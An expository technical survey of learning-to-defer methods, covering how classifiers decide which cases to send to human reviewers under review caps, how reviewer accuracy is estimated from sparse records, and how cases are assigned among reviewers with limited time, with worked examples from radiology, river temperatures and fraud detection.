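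A threshold can miss its target even when the mix of cases stays the same. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which presents a neural network with a built-in option to decline, reports that thresholds set on CIFAR-10 training images missed the intended coverage on new images by an average of 11.98 percentage points. An error that large could raise a deferral rate from 20% to 32%. The paper suggests resetting the threshold at the right percentile of a fresh set of cases, which doesn't require knowing the true answers. The chance of missing the target by more than ε is then at most 2 · exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of fresh cases. With 5,000 films, the chance of being off by more than two points is under 4%.

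That guarantee holds only while new films resemble the fresh set. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) therefore recommends setting the threshold conservatively and running statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones. Deferring far more cases than planned, such as 45% instead of 20%, can also be a sign that the patients have changed. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on coverage that holds with high probability on familiar data, so a window of cases that breaks the bound probably comes from a different mix.

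Deferring the top-ranked cases in each batch always respects the cap, but an urgent film can't wait until the evening to be ranked with the others. When cases arrive one at a time, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that the downside of a deferral depends on how busy the reviewers already are. The method also fills every slot on a quiet day, even with films that gain almost nothing from review. A sensible approach is to rank the batch and defer cases in order until the cap is reached or the gain falls below what a radiologist's time is worth.

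The ranking can also go out of date. *PairAudit* (2026) tests a remedy on network attack data, including kinds of attack absent from training. The method uses a small part of the review budget to check whether a second ranking finds more errors than the first, and switches if it does. In one test with 25,305 cases and a cap of 2,531 reviews, the check took about 6% of the budget, and reviewers corrected 328 errors on average instead of 225.

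### Training a model for a given cap

A classifier that will handle 90% of the films itself needs different strengths from one that will handle 40%. De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, built the cap on human reviews into training for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, did the same for support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible.

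In both problems, training chooses at most n cases for people to handle and fits the model to the others. Each choice of cases has its own best model, and with 400 training cases and n = 40 there are more than 10^50 choices. Both problems are NP-hard, so De and colleagues use a greedy method for the support vector machines. It starts with no cases assigned to people. At each step, it assigns the case with the largest reduction in the classifier's loss minus the person's expected error. Early steps give the reduction in loss less weight, so they favour cases that people handle well. The method stops after n steps and skips any step that would do more harm than good.

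The greedy result comes with a guarantee. If g is the reduction in the classifier's loss and c is the human error, then

g(chosen) − c(chosen) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · g(best) − c(best)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. At γ = 1 the factor in front of g(best) is 63%, and at γ = 0.1 it is under 10%. For an ordinary support vector machine, the lower bound that De and colleagues proved for γ shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of training cases, so the guarantee promises little on a large dataset.

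They tested the method on three sets of eye images, with 373 to 705 images each, and let it send at most 20% of the images to people. It beat the alternatives, including ranking by predicted error, at most of the caps tested. However, only one expert had graded each image, so they simulated the human answers by drawing random scores around that grade. In a test on artificial data, the method sent fewer cases to people than the cap allowed when the simulated people were less accurate.

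Okati and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks, which learn from small batches of training cases. For each case in a batch, their method subtracts the reviewer's loss from the model's loss. It then sets aside the cases with the largest differences, up to the cap, and trains the model only on the rest. It never sets aside a case on which the model already does better than the reviewer, so even with a cap of 100%, a batch made up of the five films would train the model on D.

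On 72 artificial data points, where people could take any share of the cases, they measured the average squared error:

| Model | Deferral rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to handle every case | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained to handle every case | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained with deferral | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained with deferral | Best for the other model | 0.0031 |

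The last row is relevant to Alves and colleagues' concern that a specialised model does badly on cases meant for people. A model trained with deferral had less than half the error of the ordinary model when each used its own rule, but it did worse than the ordinary model when it used the wrong rule. Changing the cap changes the rule, so specialising a model to one cap is risky for a service whose cap varies from week to week.

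Okati and colleagues also used 24,783 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 10,000 images of galaxies. Their method had a lower error than four alternatives, including Mozannar and Sontag's loss. But its best results came when people could review up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies, far more than a service short of reviewers could manage. The study also treated the label most people chose as the true answer, which makes people look more accurate than an independent check might.

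When a new case arrives, the system has neither the true answer nor the reviewer's answer, so it can't calculate the difference in losses. De et al. and Okati et al. therefore train another model to imitate the "defer" and "keep" decisions from training. As with any rule fitted to past data, the number of new cases it defers may exceed the cap.

Charusaie and Samadi object to training on "defer" labels because the labels lose information. Suppose a training case is labeled "defer" when the reviewer is right and the classifier is wrong, and "keep" otherwise. On one kind of film, only the reviewer is right 30% of the time, and only the classifier is right 10% of the time. On a second kind, the figures are 30% and 50%. Both kinds are labeled "defer" 30% of the time, but deferring raises accuracy by 20 points on the first and lowers it by 20 points on the second. Ranking cases by the gain from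 deferring therefore requires separate estimates of how often the classifier and the reviewer are right.

### Several limits at once

Besides a review cap, a service may have to treat two groups of people alike or keep missed diagnoses below some rate. Charusaie and Samadi handle all these limits with a generalised version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about testing one hypothesis against another. The original lemma gives the test that detects a real effect most often while keeping false alarms below a set rate. This test compares a ratio of probabilities with a threshold, and the permitted false alarm rate determines the threshold.

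In the generalised version, the system scores every possible action: each answer the classifier could give, and "defer". The score is the chance that the action leads to a correct answer, minus a penalty for each limit the action counts towards. The system takes the action with the highest score. If the only limit is the review cap, deferring uses one slot and answering uses none, so the system defers when doing so raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty, which is the shadow price.

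A second limit changes which cases go to reviewers. Suppose a system predicts whether defendants will reoffend and must give that label to about the same share of two equally large groups. The label carries a penalty of 0.10 for the group that would otherwise get it too often, and an equal bonus for the other group. Consider one defendant from each group. For both, the model estimates a 60% chance of reoffending, and a reviewer would have a 90% chance of being right and a 58% chance of predicting reoffending.

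Without the second limit, the gain from review is 30 points for both defendants. With it, the model's best score for the defendant in the first group is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the score for deferring, before subtracting the shadow price of a review slot, is 0.90 − 0.058 = 0.842, so the adjusted gain is about 34 points. For the other defendant, the scores are 0.70 and 0.958, so the adjusted gain is about 26 points. At a shadow price of 30 points, only the defendant in the first group gets a review.

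With one limit, the method can raise the charge for deferring until the share of deferred cases meets the cap, because a higher charge never increases that share. With several limits, it has to search through combinations of charges. If a charge keeps the system within one limit on a sample of n past cases, any overshoot on new cases from the same mix shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), so four times as much data cuts it by about half.

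Charusaie and Samadi tested fairness limits but not a review cap. One of their datasets covers 7,214 criminal defendants, with human predictions for 1,000 of them. The other contains 1.6 million survey records on income, for which they simulated an expert who was right 85% of the time for one racial group and 60% for the other. On the defendant data, their method came closer to equal treatment than two alternatives, but it was not always more accurate.

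### Ranking by risk or by the value of review

Many services have people review answers that a language model has already written. Starting with the answers most likely to be wrong doesn't always improve accuracy the most. The gain from reviewing an answer is the chance that it is wrong times the chance that the reviewer then fixes it, minus the chance that it is right times the chance that the reviewer spoils it. Suppose reviewers never spoil a correct answer. Reviewing an answer that has a 90% chance of being wrong, and a 10% chance of being fixed if it is, gains 9 percentage points, while reviewing one with a 60% chance of being wrong and a 90% chance of being fixed gains 54.

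Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. They built 720 answers from 60 facts about company finances and 60 scientific facts. Half the answers were correct, and half had deliberate errors of five types, such as a changed number or an exaggerated scope. One queue ranked the answers by estimated risk of being wrong. The other multiplied that risk by how easy the type of error is to repair and how serious it is. Review was capped at 20% of the answers, or 144, and a wrong answer counted as repaired if a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence.

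| Queue | Wrong answers nobody reviewed | Wrong answers left after review |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unreviewed. Both queues contained almost as many wrong answers as possible, but reviewers could repair about 102 of those in the value queue and only about 43 in the risk queue. When only 5% of all answers were wrong, the value queue still left fewer errors after review, 55.1% compared with 63.2%.

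The result depends on numbers that Park and colleagues chose by hand for how repairable and how serious each type of error is. The rules that decided whether a repair succeeded also depend on the type of error, which favored the ranking. When they raised the repairability numbers by 0.2, the value queue's advantage nearly disappeared, at 88.8% compared with 88.1% for the risk queue. With random changes of up to 0.3, the value queue won in 84.3% of trials.

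With the value queue, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by seriousness, also rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. The queue selected almost all the changed numbers for review and none of the exaggerated scopes. The study supports the argument that ranking the same answers by risk and by gain can give very different orders, but no human reviewers took part, so it can't show how large the difference is in a real review team.

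### Deferral for river temperatures

Yu and colleagues studied a case where the errors have very unequal costs. Water above 18°C can harm salmon in the Columbia River in the north-western United States, and their model predicts from weather and river flow whether the water will be too warm on a given day. They trained it on days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 on, and it was right on 92.7% of them. In their main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, a day the model calls safe should go to review if the model's chance of error is above 1%, and a day it calls warm only if that chance is above 33%.

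Without a cap on reviews, Chow's rule, which uses the model's own confidence, had a cost of 0.416 per day and sent 31.0% of days to review. A separate model trained to predict errors from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day was, ranked errors better but had a higher cost of 0.567 per day, with 44.0% of days reviewed. Yu and colleagues explain that it had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples. Lowering the original model's warning threshold, with no reviewer, had a cost of 0.596, only slightly higher than that of the error-predicting model.

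Under a fixed review rate, the best way of ranking the days changed with the rate:

| Share of days reviewed | Cheapest ranking |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | A model that predicts errors directly from weather and flow data |
| 15–20% | Chow's rule |
| 30–50% | Selective classification, a plain confidence ranking |

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies systems that outline regions in medical images, reports that one deferral rule removed the most errors when people checked 5–10% of the image and another did best at 20–30%, though the two were almost tied at 20%. A service should therefore compare deferral rules at the amount its own reviewers can check.

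Yu and colleagues made every method review exactly the stated share of days, even when a review cost more than it saved. An "at most" cap would have let the methods skip those days, as with film D. They kept the forced quota when they moved the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. A detector for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so without a cap the system reviewed everything. With a quota of half the days and a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, the system's cost was 1.773, compared with 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. The detector identified the rivers as unfamiliar, but this was little help in choosing which days to review.

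They also simulated imperfect reviewers. When a reviewer who was right on 90% of days took the 44.0% of days that the error-predicting model had sent for review, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%, from 92.7% with no review. The model being reviewed was already right on 93.05% of those days, so this reviewer lowered accuracy on them by about 3 points, or 1.3 points overall. A reviewer who was right on 95% of days raised overall accuracy to 93.6%.

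The deferral rule was built to reduce costs, but this test measured accuracy, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that costs rose. Telling the rule how accurate the reviewer was lowered the cost from 1.994 to 1.563 when the reviewer was right 70% of the time, but that is still far above the adjusted model's cost of 0.596 with no reviewer. The task is also fairly easy, since a model that knew only the month was right 94.1% of the time. The simulated reviewer was equally accurate on every day, while real reviewers probably find some days harder.

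## How does the system estimate how often a reviewer is wrong?

A radiologist may spot a collapsed lung almost every time but often miss a small nodule. The deferral rule needs the probability that a given radiologist is right on a given film. That probability isn't recorded anywhere, so the system has to estimate it from past films that have both the radiologist's answer and the correct one.

With several reviewers, the usual extension of the softmax loss gives each one a separate "defer" score and rewards a high score when that reviewer is right. Computing the loss on one film therefore requires an answer from every reviewer, and few workplaces have many films that every reviewer has read. For three radiologists and 10,000 films, the loss requires 30,000 readings, while ordinary work produces about 10,000.

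Public datasets that record each reviewer's answers also have large gaps. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) used 4,374 chest X-rays. Each of 22 radiologists had labelled only some of them, with little overlap, and the most active had read 2,350. In the paper's set of mouse-bone images, only 8 of 79 annotators had labelled every image. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves guarantees for deferral among several reviewers but leaves missing answers to future work.

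### Filling in missing answers

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, generate the radiologist's missing answers. They first train a network on all the films and their true diagnoses to represent each film as a list of numbers. They then train a small expertise model on the few films the radiologist did read. This model predicts only whether the radiologist was right, because learning which wrong answer a person would give takes more data. For every other film, the system records the true diagnosis if the expertise model predicts that the radiologist would be right, and a random wrong one if not. Any of the usual training methods can then use the completed records.

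The expertise model also learns from the films the radiologist didn't read. In one version, it makes a prediction for a lightly altered copy of such a film. If that prediction is confident enough, training pushes the model to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy.

Hemmer and colleagues tested this on the radiologist with 2,350 films, for airspace opacity. With 12 of the radiologist's answers, six per class, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 99.1% of the accuracy it had with the full set of answers, and two other methods reached 98.8%. All three were more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone. The percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, since the classifier would have supplied part of that accuracy anyway.

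It's also doubtful how much 12 answers can show about a good reader. If a radiologist is right 90% of the time, 12 answers contain 1.2 mistakes on average, and 28% of such samples contain none. Hemmer and colleagues scored the expertise model using F0.5, which combines how often its "right" verdicts are correct with the share of truly right answers it finds. The model scored about 92.6% for this radiologist. Assuming that "right" is the positive class, a model that labeled every answer "right" would score about 92% for a reader who is 90% accurate.

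A weaker reviewer's mistakes are easier to learn. For a simulated person who could recognize 60 of 100 kinds of object, the score rose from 79.7% with 40 answers to 87.0% with 5,000.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether the invented answers widened the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. The gap between men and women narrowed under two of the three training methods. The gaps between age groups grew under all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. They found no systematic effect, but the growth in the age gaps should be checked before anyone uses the method on patients.

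### Choosing which cases to label

Hemmer and colleagues randomly picked the films for the radiologist to label. Charusaie and colleagues instead choose them with a procedure they call Disagreement on Disagreements. It starts with a family of candidate functions that each predict, for every film, whether the radiologist will be wrong. The radiologist reads only films on which the candidates disagree, the procedure discards every candidate that predicted wrongly, and the cycle repeats. The surviving candidates then supply the missing right-or-wrong labels for training the classifier and the deferral rule.

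Suppose films vary only in how faint the abnormality is, and the radiologist misses everything fainter than some unknown point. If the system chooses each film so that the radiologist's answer halves the range in which that point could lie, ten films locate it to within a thousandth of the scale. Charusaie and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for an error of ε grows roughly as log(1/ε), while their guarantee for randomly chosen films requires about 1/ε² answers. Lowering the target error from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the number of answers needed with chosen films and multiplies the number for random films by 100.

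The proof assumes that one candidate predicts all of the radiologist's mistakes, and that some pair of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors. But radiologists don't always read the same film the same way twice, and a single slip would make the procedure permanently discard the best candidate. Charusaie and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial points between 0 and 1, where the simulated person was always wrong above 0.3 and always right below. It needed fewer human answers than random choice did, but the simulated person's mistakes were perfectly predictable, as the proof assumes. The researchers expect that the procedure can be extended to inconsistent reviewers.

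### Reviewers the system has never seen

Both methods so far learn about one known person, but hospitals use temporary doctors and hire new staff. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train one deferral rule on both the case and a "context set", a small set of cases the current reviewer has already answered. They suggest that a doctor could produce this set by diagnosing a few old cases as a "warm-up" before a shift. Because training draws on many reviewers, the rule learns to assess a reviewer from a context set, even one it has not seen before.

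One version starts with a rule for the average reviewer and adjusts it with a few training steps on the context set. The other uses a network to summarise the context set, with no further training. This network can give more weight to answers on cases that resemble the current one, so a radiologist who is poor overall but good with bedside films can still receive a bedside film.

In a simulation with reviewers who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, the rule designed for the average reviewer deferred the same cases whoever was on duty. It sent too many to the worst reviewer and too few to the best. The adaptive rule sent no cases to the worst reviewer, and sent the best reviewer all the cases on which the classifier did no better than chance.

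Tailor and colleagues then simulated ten reviewers for training on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, and replaced five of them with new ones for testing. The adaptive rule's advantage shrank as the reviewers' specialities became more alike. The context sets held 50 answers for photographs and signs and 140 for skin lesions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a malpractice case in which the average reading load was 50 films a day. At that rate, a radiologist would need one to three days to complete a context set, so a hospital would do better to use records of recent work instead.

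When the context set is missing, the version that summarises it keeps nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but that depends on how accurate the available reviewer is. On the film where the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist 90%, keeping the case lowers the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. Tailor and colleagues also suggest falling back on the rule for the average reviewer, which seems the better default wherever reviewers usually beat the classifier.

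The approach assumes that new reviewers come from the same population as the old ones. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traces failures on unfamiliar reviewers to the way a network receives their skills, as a list with a fixed place for each class. The network can then learn shortcuts, such as that reviewers who do well on the third class usually do badly on the seventh, which may not hold for someone trained elsewhere. The paper proposes a rule that receives no class identities, only structural facts such as the classifier's confidence in its top answer and the reviewer's estimated skill on that class, so renaming the classes can't change its decision.

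The skill estimate is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior expectation and shifts as answers come in. If the prior counts as ten past answers, eight of them right, a radiologist who then gets one of four collapsed lungs right has an estimated skill of 9/14, or 64%, rather than 25%. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes an earlier expert-agnostic method by Strong and colleagues in similar terms. The identity-free rule did consistently better with unseen reviewers on medical images and on photographs labelled by real people, and it needed fewer human answers than the alternatives. However, its profile of a reviewer is the same for every case, so it can't record that someone reads pneumonia well on routine films and badly on bedside ones. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses changing staff and scarce answers together.

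### Probabilistic learning to defer

Nguyen and colleagues object that filling in answers before training carries any mistakes forward into the deferral rule. Their method estimates the missing answers and trains the rule at the same time. It treats the classifier as one more decision-maker beside the M human reviewers, and describes the true answer y on case x with a mixture model:

P(y | x) = Σ g_n(x) · P_n(y | x)

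The sum runs over all M + 1 decision-makers. P_n(y | x) is the chance that decision-maker n gives the answer y on case x. The weight g_n(x) is the probability of sending the case to n. A network called the gating model computes these weights, so it serves as the deferral rule. Each human reviewer also has a network that imitates their answers.

During training, the system has to estimate who should have decided each case and what the reviewers who never saw it would have answered. Expectation–maximisation alternates between estimating hidden quantities like these with the current model (the E step) and refitting the model to the estimates (the M step).

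For example, radiologist A might read an abnormal film correctly while radiologist B never sees it. The E step multiplies each decision-maker's current weight by the chance that they give the true answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A's chance here is an invented 90%, rather than 100%, because the method treats recorded answers as slightly uncertain to keep the arithmetic stable.

| | Weight before | Chance of the true answer | Weight after | Weight after, if A had misread the film |
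|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 50% | 60% | 41% | 61% |
| Radiologist A | 30% | 90% (10% if misread) | 37% | 6% |
| Radiologist B | 20% | 80% (from B's network) | 22% | 33% |

The E step also estimates B's missing answer, starting from what B's network predicts. The weights and the missing answers depend on each other, so the E step updates them in turn for ten rounds. The M step then trains the gating model to match the new weights, each reviewer's network on that person's real and estimated answers, and the classifier on the true answers.

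### A workload limit inside the E step

On its own, this procedure favours the most accurate decision-maker. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each decision-maker and add a calculation between the E and M steps. This calculation finds the weights closest to the original ones that keep each decision-maker's average weight within the limits. It does this by multiplying each decision-maker's weight by a factor that stays the same across cases, then rescaling the weights.

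Suppose the radiologist's weight is 90% on one film and 50% on another, an average of 70%, and the limit is 50%. Multiplying the radiologist's weights by 1/3 and rescaling each film's weights to sum to 100% gives the radiologist 75% and 25%, which average exactly 50%. The factor acts like a shadow price because it penalizes using the radiologist equally on every film. The M step then trains the gating model on the adjusted weights, so the limit becomes part of the model's rule for assigning films.

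The team first tried a simpler method, adding a penalty for missing the target coverage. With a 20% target on CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%, and training didn't settle at any value they tried in between. They also object to ranking cases after training, because that requires having all the new cases in advance. A threshold taken from past cases avoids that problem.

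Their own limit holds only on average over the batch of cases in each training step, so small batches make the results worse. On images of colon tissue with 30% of answers missing, increasing the batch from 20 to 100 images raised the area under the accuracy–coverage curve from 87.6 to 90.5 out of 100.

### Results with missing answers

Nguyen and colleagues deleted a share of the reviewers' answers at random and used that area to compare three approaches. One used only the remaining answers. Another filled in the gaps first, and the table gives the better of its two versions. The photographs had two simulated reviewers, each always right on half of the 20 object groups and wrong half the time on the rest. The reviewers were real people for the colon tissue (two pathologists) and the mouse bone (eight annotators).

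| Data | Answers missing | Gaps ignored | Gaps filled in first | Expectation–maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| | 50% | 70.8 | 67.3 | 72.1 |
| | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Colon tissue | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| | 50% | 87.5 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| | 50% | 80.3 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

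The new method came first in every row. On the photographs, its lead over ignoring missing answers grew from 0.5 points to 3.5 as more answers went missing. Filling in the missing answers first did worst on the photographs, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the simulated mistakes being random, so that similar images didn't have similar answers. Their version of filling in also appears to skip Hemmer and colleagues' first step, training on the true diagnoses, which had made the filled-in answers much better.

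With no answers missing, all the approaches are identical and score 75.4 on photographs, 89.5 on colon tissue and 79.6 on mouse bone. On the last two, the method did better with 30% of the answers missing than with none missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the mouse-bone result to annotators whose accuracy changed between the training and test images. The most accurate annotator in training was right on 86.59% of images, and another was right on 86.54%. On the test images, the first scored 84.45% and the second 87.56%, so a system that had learned to prefer the first would have chosen the less accurate of the two.

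With three pathologists and a coverage of about 25%, the system without a workload limit sent 46% of all images to the strongest pathologist. Giving the pathologists equal shares of the deferred images cut that to 26% and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.4%.

Real records are harder to learn from than records with entries deleted at random. A hospital may give its hardest films to its senior radiologists, who then look less accurate than they are unless the system can recognise hard films. The method also needs a separate network for each reviewer, and training with eight reviewers took 12.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 4.4 hours when the missing entries were ignored. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar reviewers or using one network for all of them, as Alves and colleagues' pooled expertise model does. They also suggest tracking each person's accuracy during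 the day to detect fatigue, but have not built this.

### How a bad estimate changes the decision

Suppose a radiologist has time for one of these two films, and the system overrates the radiologist by ten points on bedside films.

| Film | Classifier right | Radiologist right | True gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside | 70% | 75% | +5 points | +15 points |
| Routine | 75% | 85% | +10 points | +10 points |

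The system sends the bedside film and loses half the benefit of the slot. If it had overrated the radiologist by ten points on both films, the estimated gains would be 15 and 20, and it would still send the right film. An error that is the same on every film doesn't matter with a single reviewer and a full list, but when there are slots to spare, it makes the system send the radiologist films that the classifier reads slightly better.

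When the reviewer's time is limited, the expertise model mainly has to rank cases by how likely the reviewer is to get them wrong. It can fail at this even if it estimates the reviewer's average accuracy correctly, or scores well by predicting "right" for a reader who usually is. A better check is to sort new films by the predicted chance of a mistake and see whether the radiologist's actual mistakes are concentrated near the top.

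### When the truth is disputed

All these methods learn a reviewer's mistakes by comparing the reviewer's answers with a true label, which is often itself a vote. For the colon tissue, the label was the majority vote of three pathologists, who were also the reviewers, so the strongest reviewer's 99% accuracy means that this pathologist almost always agreed with the majority.

Scoring reviewers against a majority vote inflates their apparent accuracy, even when they work independently. Suppose three radiologists each read a yes/no finding correctly 80% of the time. Each one disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer, which happens in 16% of cases. Each radiologist therefore appears 84% accurate, and the vote itself is wrong on about 10% of films. A radiologist who correctly spots something that the other two miss is marked wrong, and the deferral rule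 learns to send that person fewer such films.

For the chest X-rays, a panel of radiologists discussed disagreements for up to five rounds. This should remove careless mistakes, but the panel would still miss a finding that nobody can see on the film. A lab test or later scan, where one exists, gives a label that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

### When the reviewer and the classifier share mistakes

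Suppose a classifier and a radiologist are each right on 900 of 1,000 films. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist would correctly read 90 of the 100 films the classifier gets wrong. If half of the radiologist's mistakes fall on those same films, that number drops to 50. Both are 90% accurate in either case, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A perfect estimate for each film would include this effect, but an expertise model that works from the classifier's description of a film may miss it. If the network represents a faint tumour much like normal tissue, the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the expertise model may treat the film as an easy one that the radiologist will also get right. Review then appears to offer no gain, so the film stays with the classifier. If the people who set the true labels also missed the tumour, the mistake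 doesn't appear in the data.

*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, by Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, models how reviewers' answers are correlated. The method starts with a classifier's probabilities, represents the reviewers' answers through shared hidden factors, and simulates how much another opinion would help before asking for it. In a model of this kind, a second radiologist who tends to make the same mistakes as the first adds less information than an equally accurate one whose mistakes are independent.

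## How are cases shared among reviewers with different skills and limits?

When there are several reviewers, the system has to decide which cases to defer and who takes each one. If everyone has unlimited time, each case can go to the classifier or reviewer most likely to get it right. When each reviewer's time is limited, the same rule can waste the best reviewer's time on cases that others would handle almost as well.

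Suppose cases X and Y arrive when each of two reviewers has one slot left. Their chances of being right are:

| | Case X | Case Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Reviewer 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the system takes the cases in order, X takes reviewer 1's only slot and Y goes to reviewer 2. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving X to reviewer 2 and Y to reviewer 1 raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. With 100 cases of each kind and 100 slots for each reviewer, the second assignment is expected to produce 25 more correct decisions.

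Assigning the cases in order of arrival would have worked if Y had arrived first, so the result depends on chance. Starting with the surest match doesn't help, because that match is reviewer 1 on X, at 95%. Reviewer 1 is better than reviewer 2 by only 5 points on X but by 30 on Y, so reviewer 1's slot is better used on Y.

### The assignment problem

Let p_ij be the probability that decision-maker j gets case i right, where j is the classifier or one of the reviewers. Let A_ij be 1 if j decides case i and 0 if not. The task is to

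maximise Σ_i Σ_j p_ij · A_ij

under two conditions. Each case has exactly one decision-maker, so Σ_j A_ij = 1 for every case i. Each reviewer stays within a cap of H_j cases for the day, so Σ_i A_ij ≤ H_j for every reviewer j. The classifier has no cap.

Alves and colleagues set up the problem this way for fraud alerts, though their printed formula has "arg min" where their text describes a maximum. They set the caps for each batch of cases, such as a day's, because balancing the work over a month could still leave reviewers with more cases than they can handle on some days. Their main version gives each reviewer an exact number of cases, but they note that an upper limit would also work. The upper limit is safer, since an exact number can force reviewers to take cases that the classifier would handle better.

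Each reviewer now has a separate shadow price. One more slot for reviewer 1 would let that person take both X and Y, which raises the expected total from 1.80 to 1.85, so reviewer 1's price is 5 points. One more slot for reviewer 2 would add nothing. A manager who can pay for an hour of overtime should therefore offer it to reviewer 1.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each decision-maker has a fixed share of a long stream of cases, the best rule is to subtract a price like these from each one's chance of being right and pick the highest result. In the example, X and Y go to the right people whenever reviewer 1's price is between 5 and 30 points higher than reviewer 2's.

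As with a single reviewer, an error in the estimates that is the same on every case doesn't change which split is best when all the lists are full. For example, if the system overrates reviewer 2 by 10 points on both X and Y, the better split still leads by 25 points.

Alves and colleagues solve the problem with CP-SAT, a free constraint solver from Google that tries several search strategies at once. They warn that solving times can grow exponentially with the number of cases, and report no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. However, the problem in this form is a transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming solves exactly and quickly. A general solver becomes useful when a service adds rules, such as barring two particular reviewers from sharing a group of linked cases.

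### One expertise model for the whole team

Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), has three parts: a classifier, an expertise model and the solver. The expertise model takes a case and a reviewer's identity and predicts whether that reviewer will be right. One model covers the whole team, so it can learn what makes a case hard from everyone's decisions and still learn how individuals differ. Training it requires only one reviewer's answer per past case.

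The service applies the caps only in the last step, so if two analysts call in sick, it sets their caps to zero for that day and reruns the solver.

In fraud detection, accepting a fraudulent application usually costs much more than rejecting an honest one. DeCCaF accounts for this by weighting each past case in its training data in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. Suppose a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.057. For an application with a 10% chance of fraud, the expected cost is 0.10 for accepting and 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.051 for rejecting. A classifier trained on the weighted data gives this application a fraud score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.051), or 66%, and rejects it.

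Re-weighting gives the right decision on each case separately, but it distorts the comparison between cases when a reviewer has time for only one of them. Suppose one alert has a 50% chance of fraud and another has a 5% chance. Review would raise the re-weighted chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points on the first alert and 15 on the second, so the solver picks the second. But the average cost at stake is 0.53 on the first and only 0.10 on the second, so reviewing the second saves 0.016, while reviewing the first would save 0.053. Multiplying each case's score by its average cost at stake before running the solver would correct this.

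### The test on fraud alerts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate model screened the applications and raised alerts, which DeCCaF then divided among the classifier and nine simulated analysts. The analysts' errors depended on the details of the application and on the screening model's score. Some analysts had a higher average misclassification cost than the classifier, and others had a lower one. Each past alert had gone to one analyst at random, so there were about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

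Six scenarios combined two alert rates with three cost ratios, and each scenario had its own team of analysts. Each scenario had 25 tests, which varied the random history of past decisions and the analysts' capacity limits. The main comparison was with the one-vs-all method, which used a separate model for each analyst. It sent each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst had reached their limit.

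The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud costs 1. The last column gives the share of the 25 tests in which DeCCaF had a lower cost than one-vs-all.

| Honest applications flagged | False alarms as costly as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | DeCCaF beat one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 52% |
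| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 76% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 84% |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 100% |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 96% |

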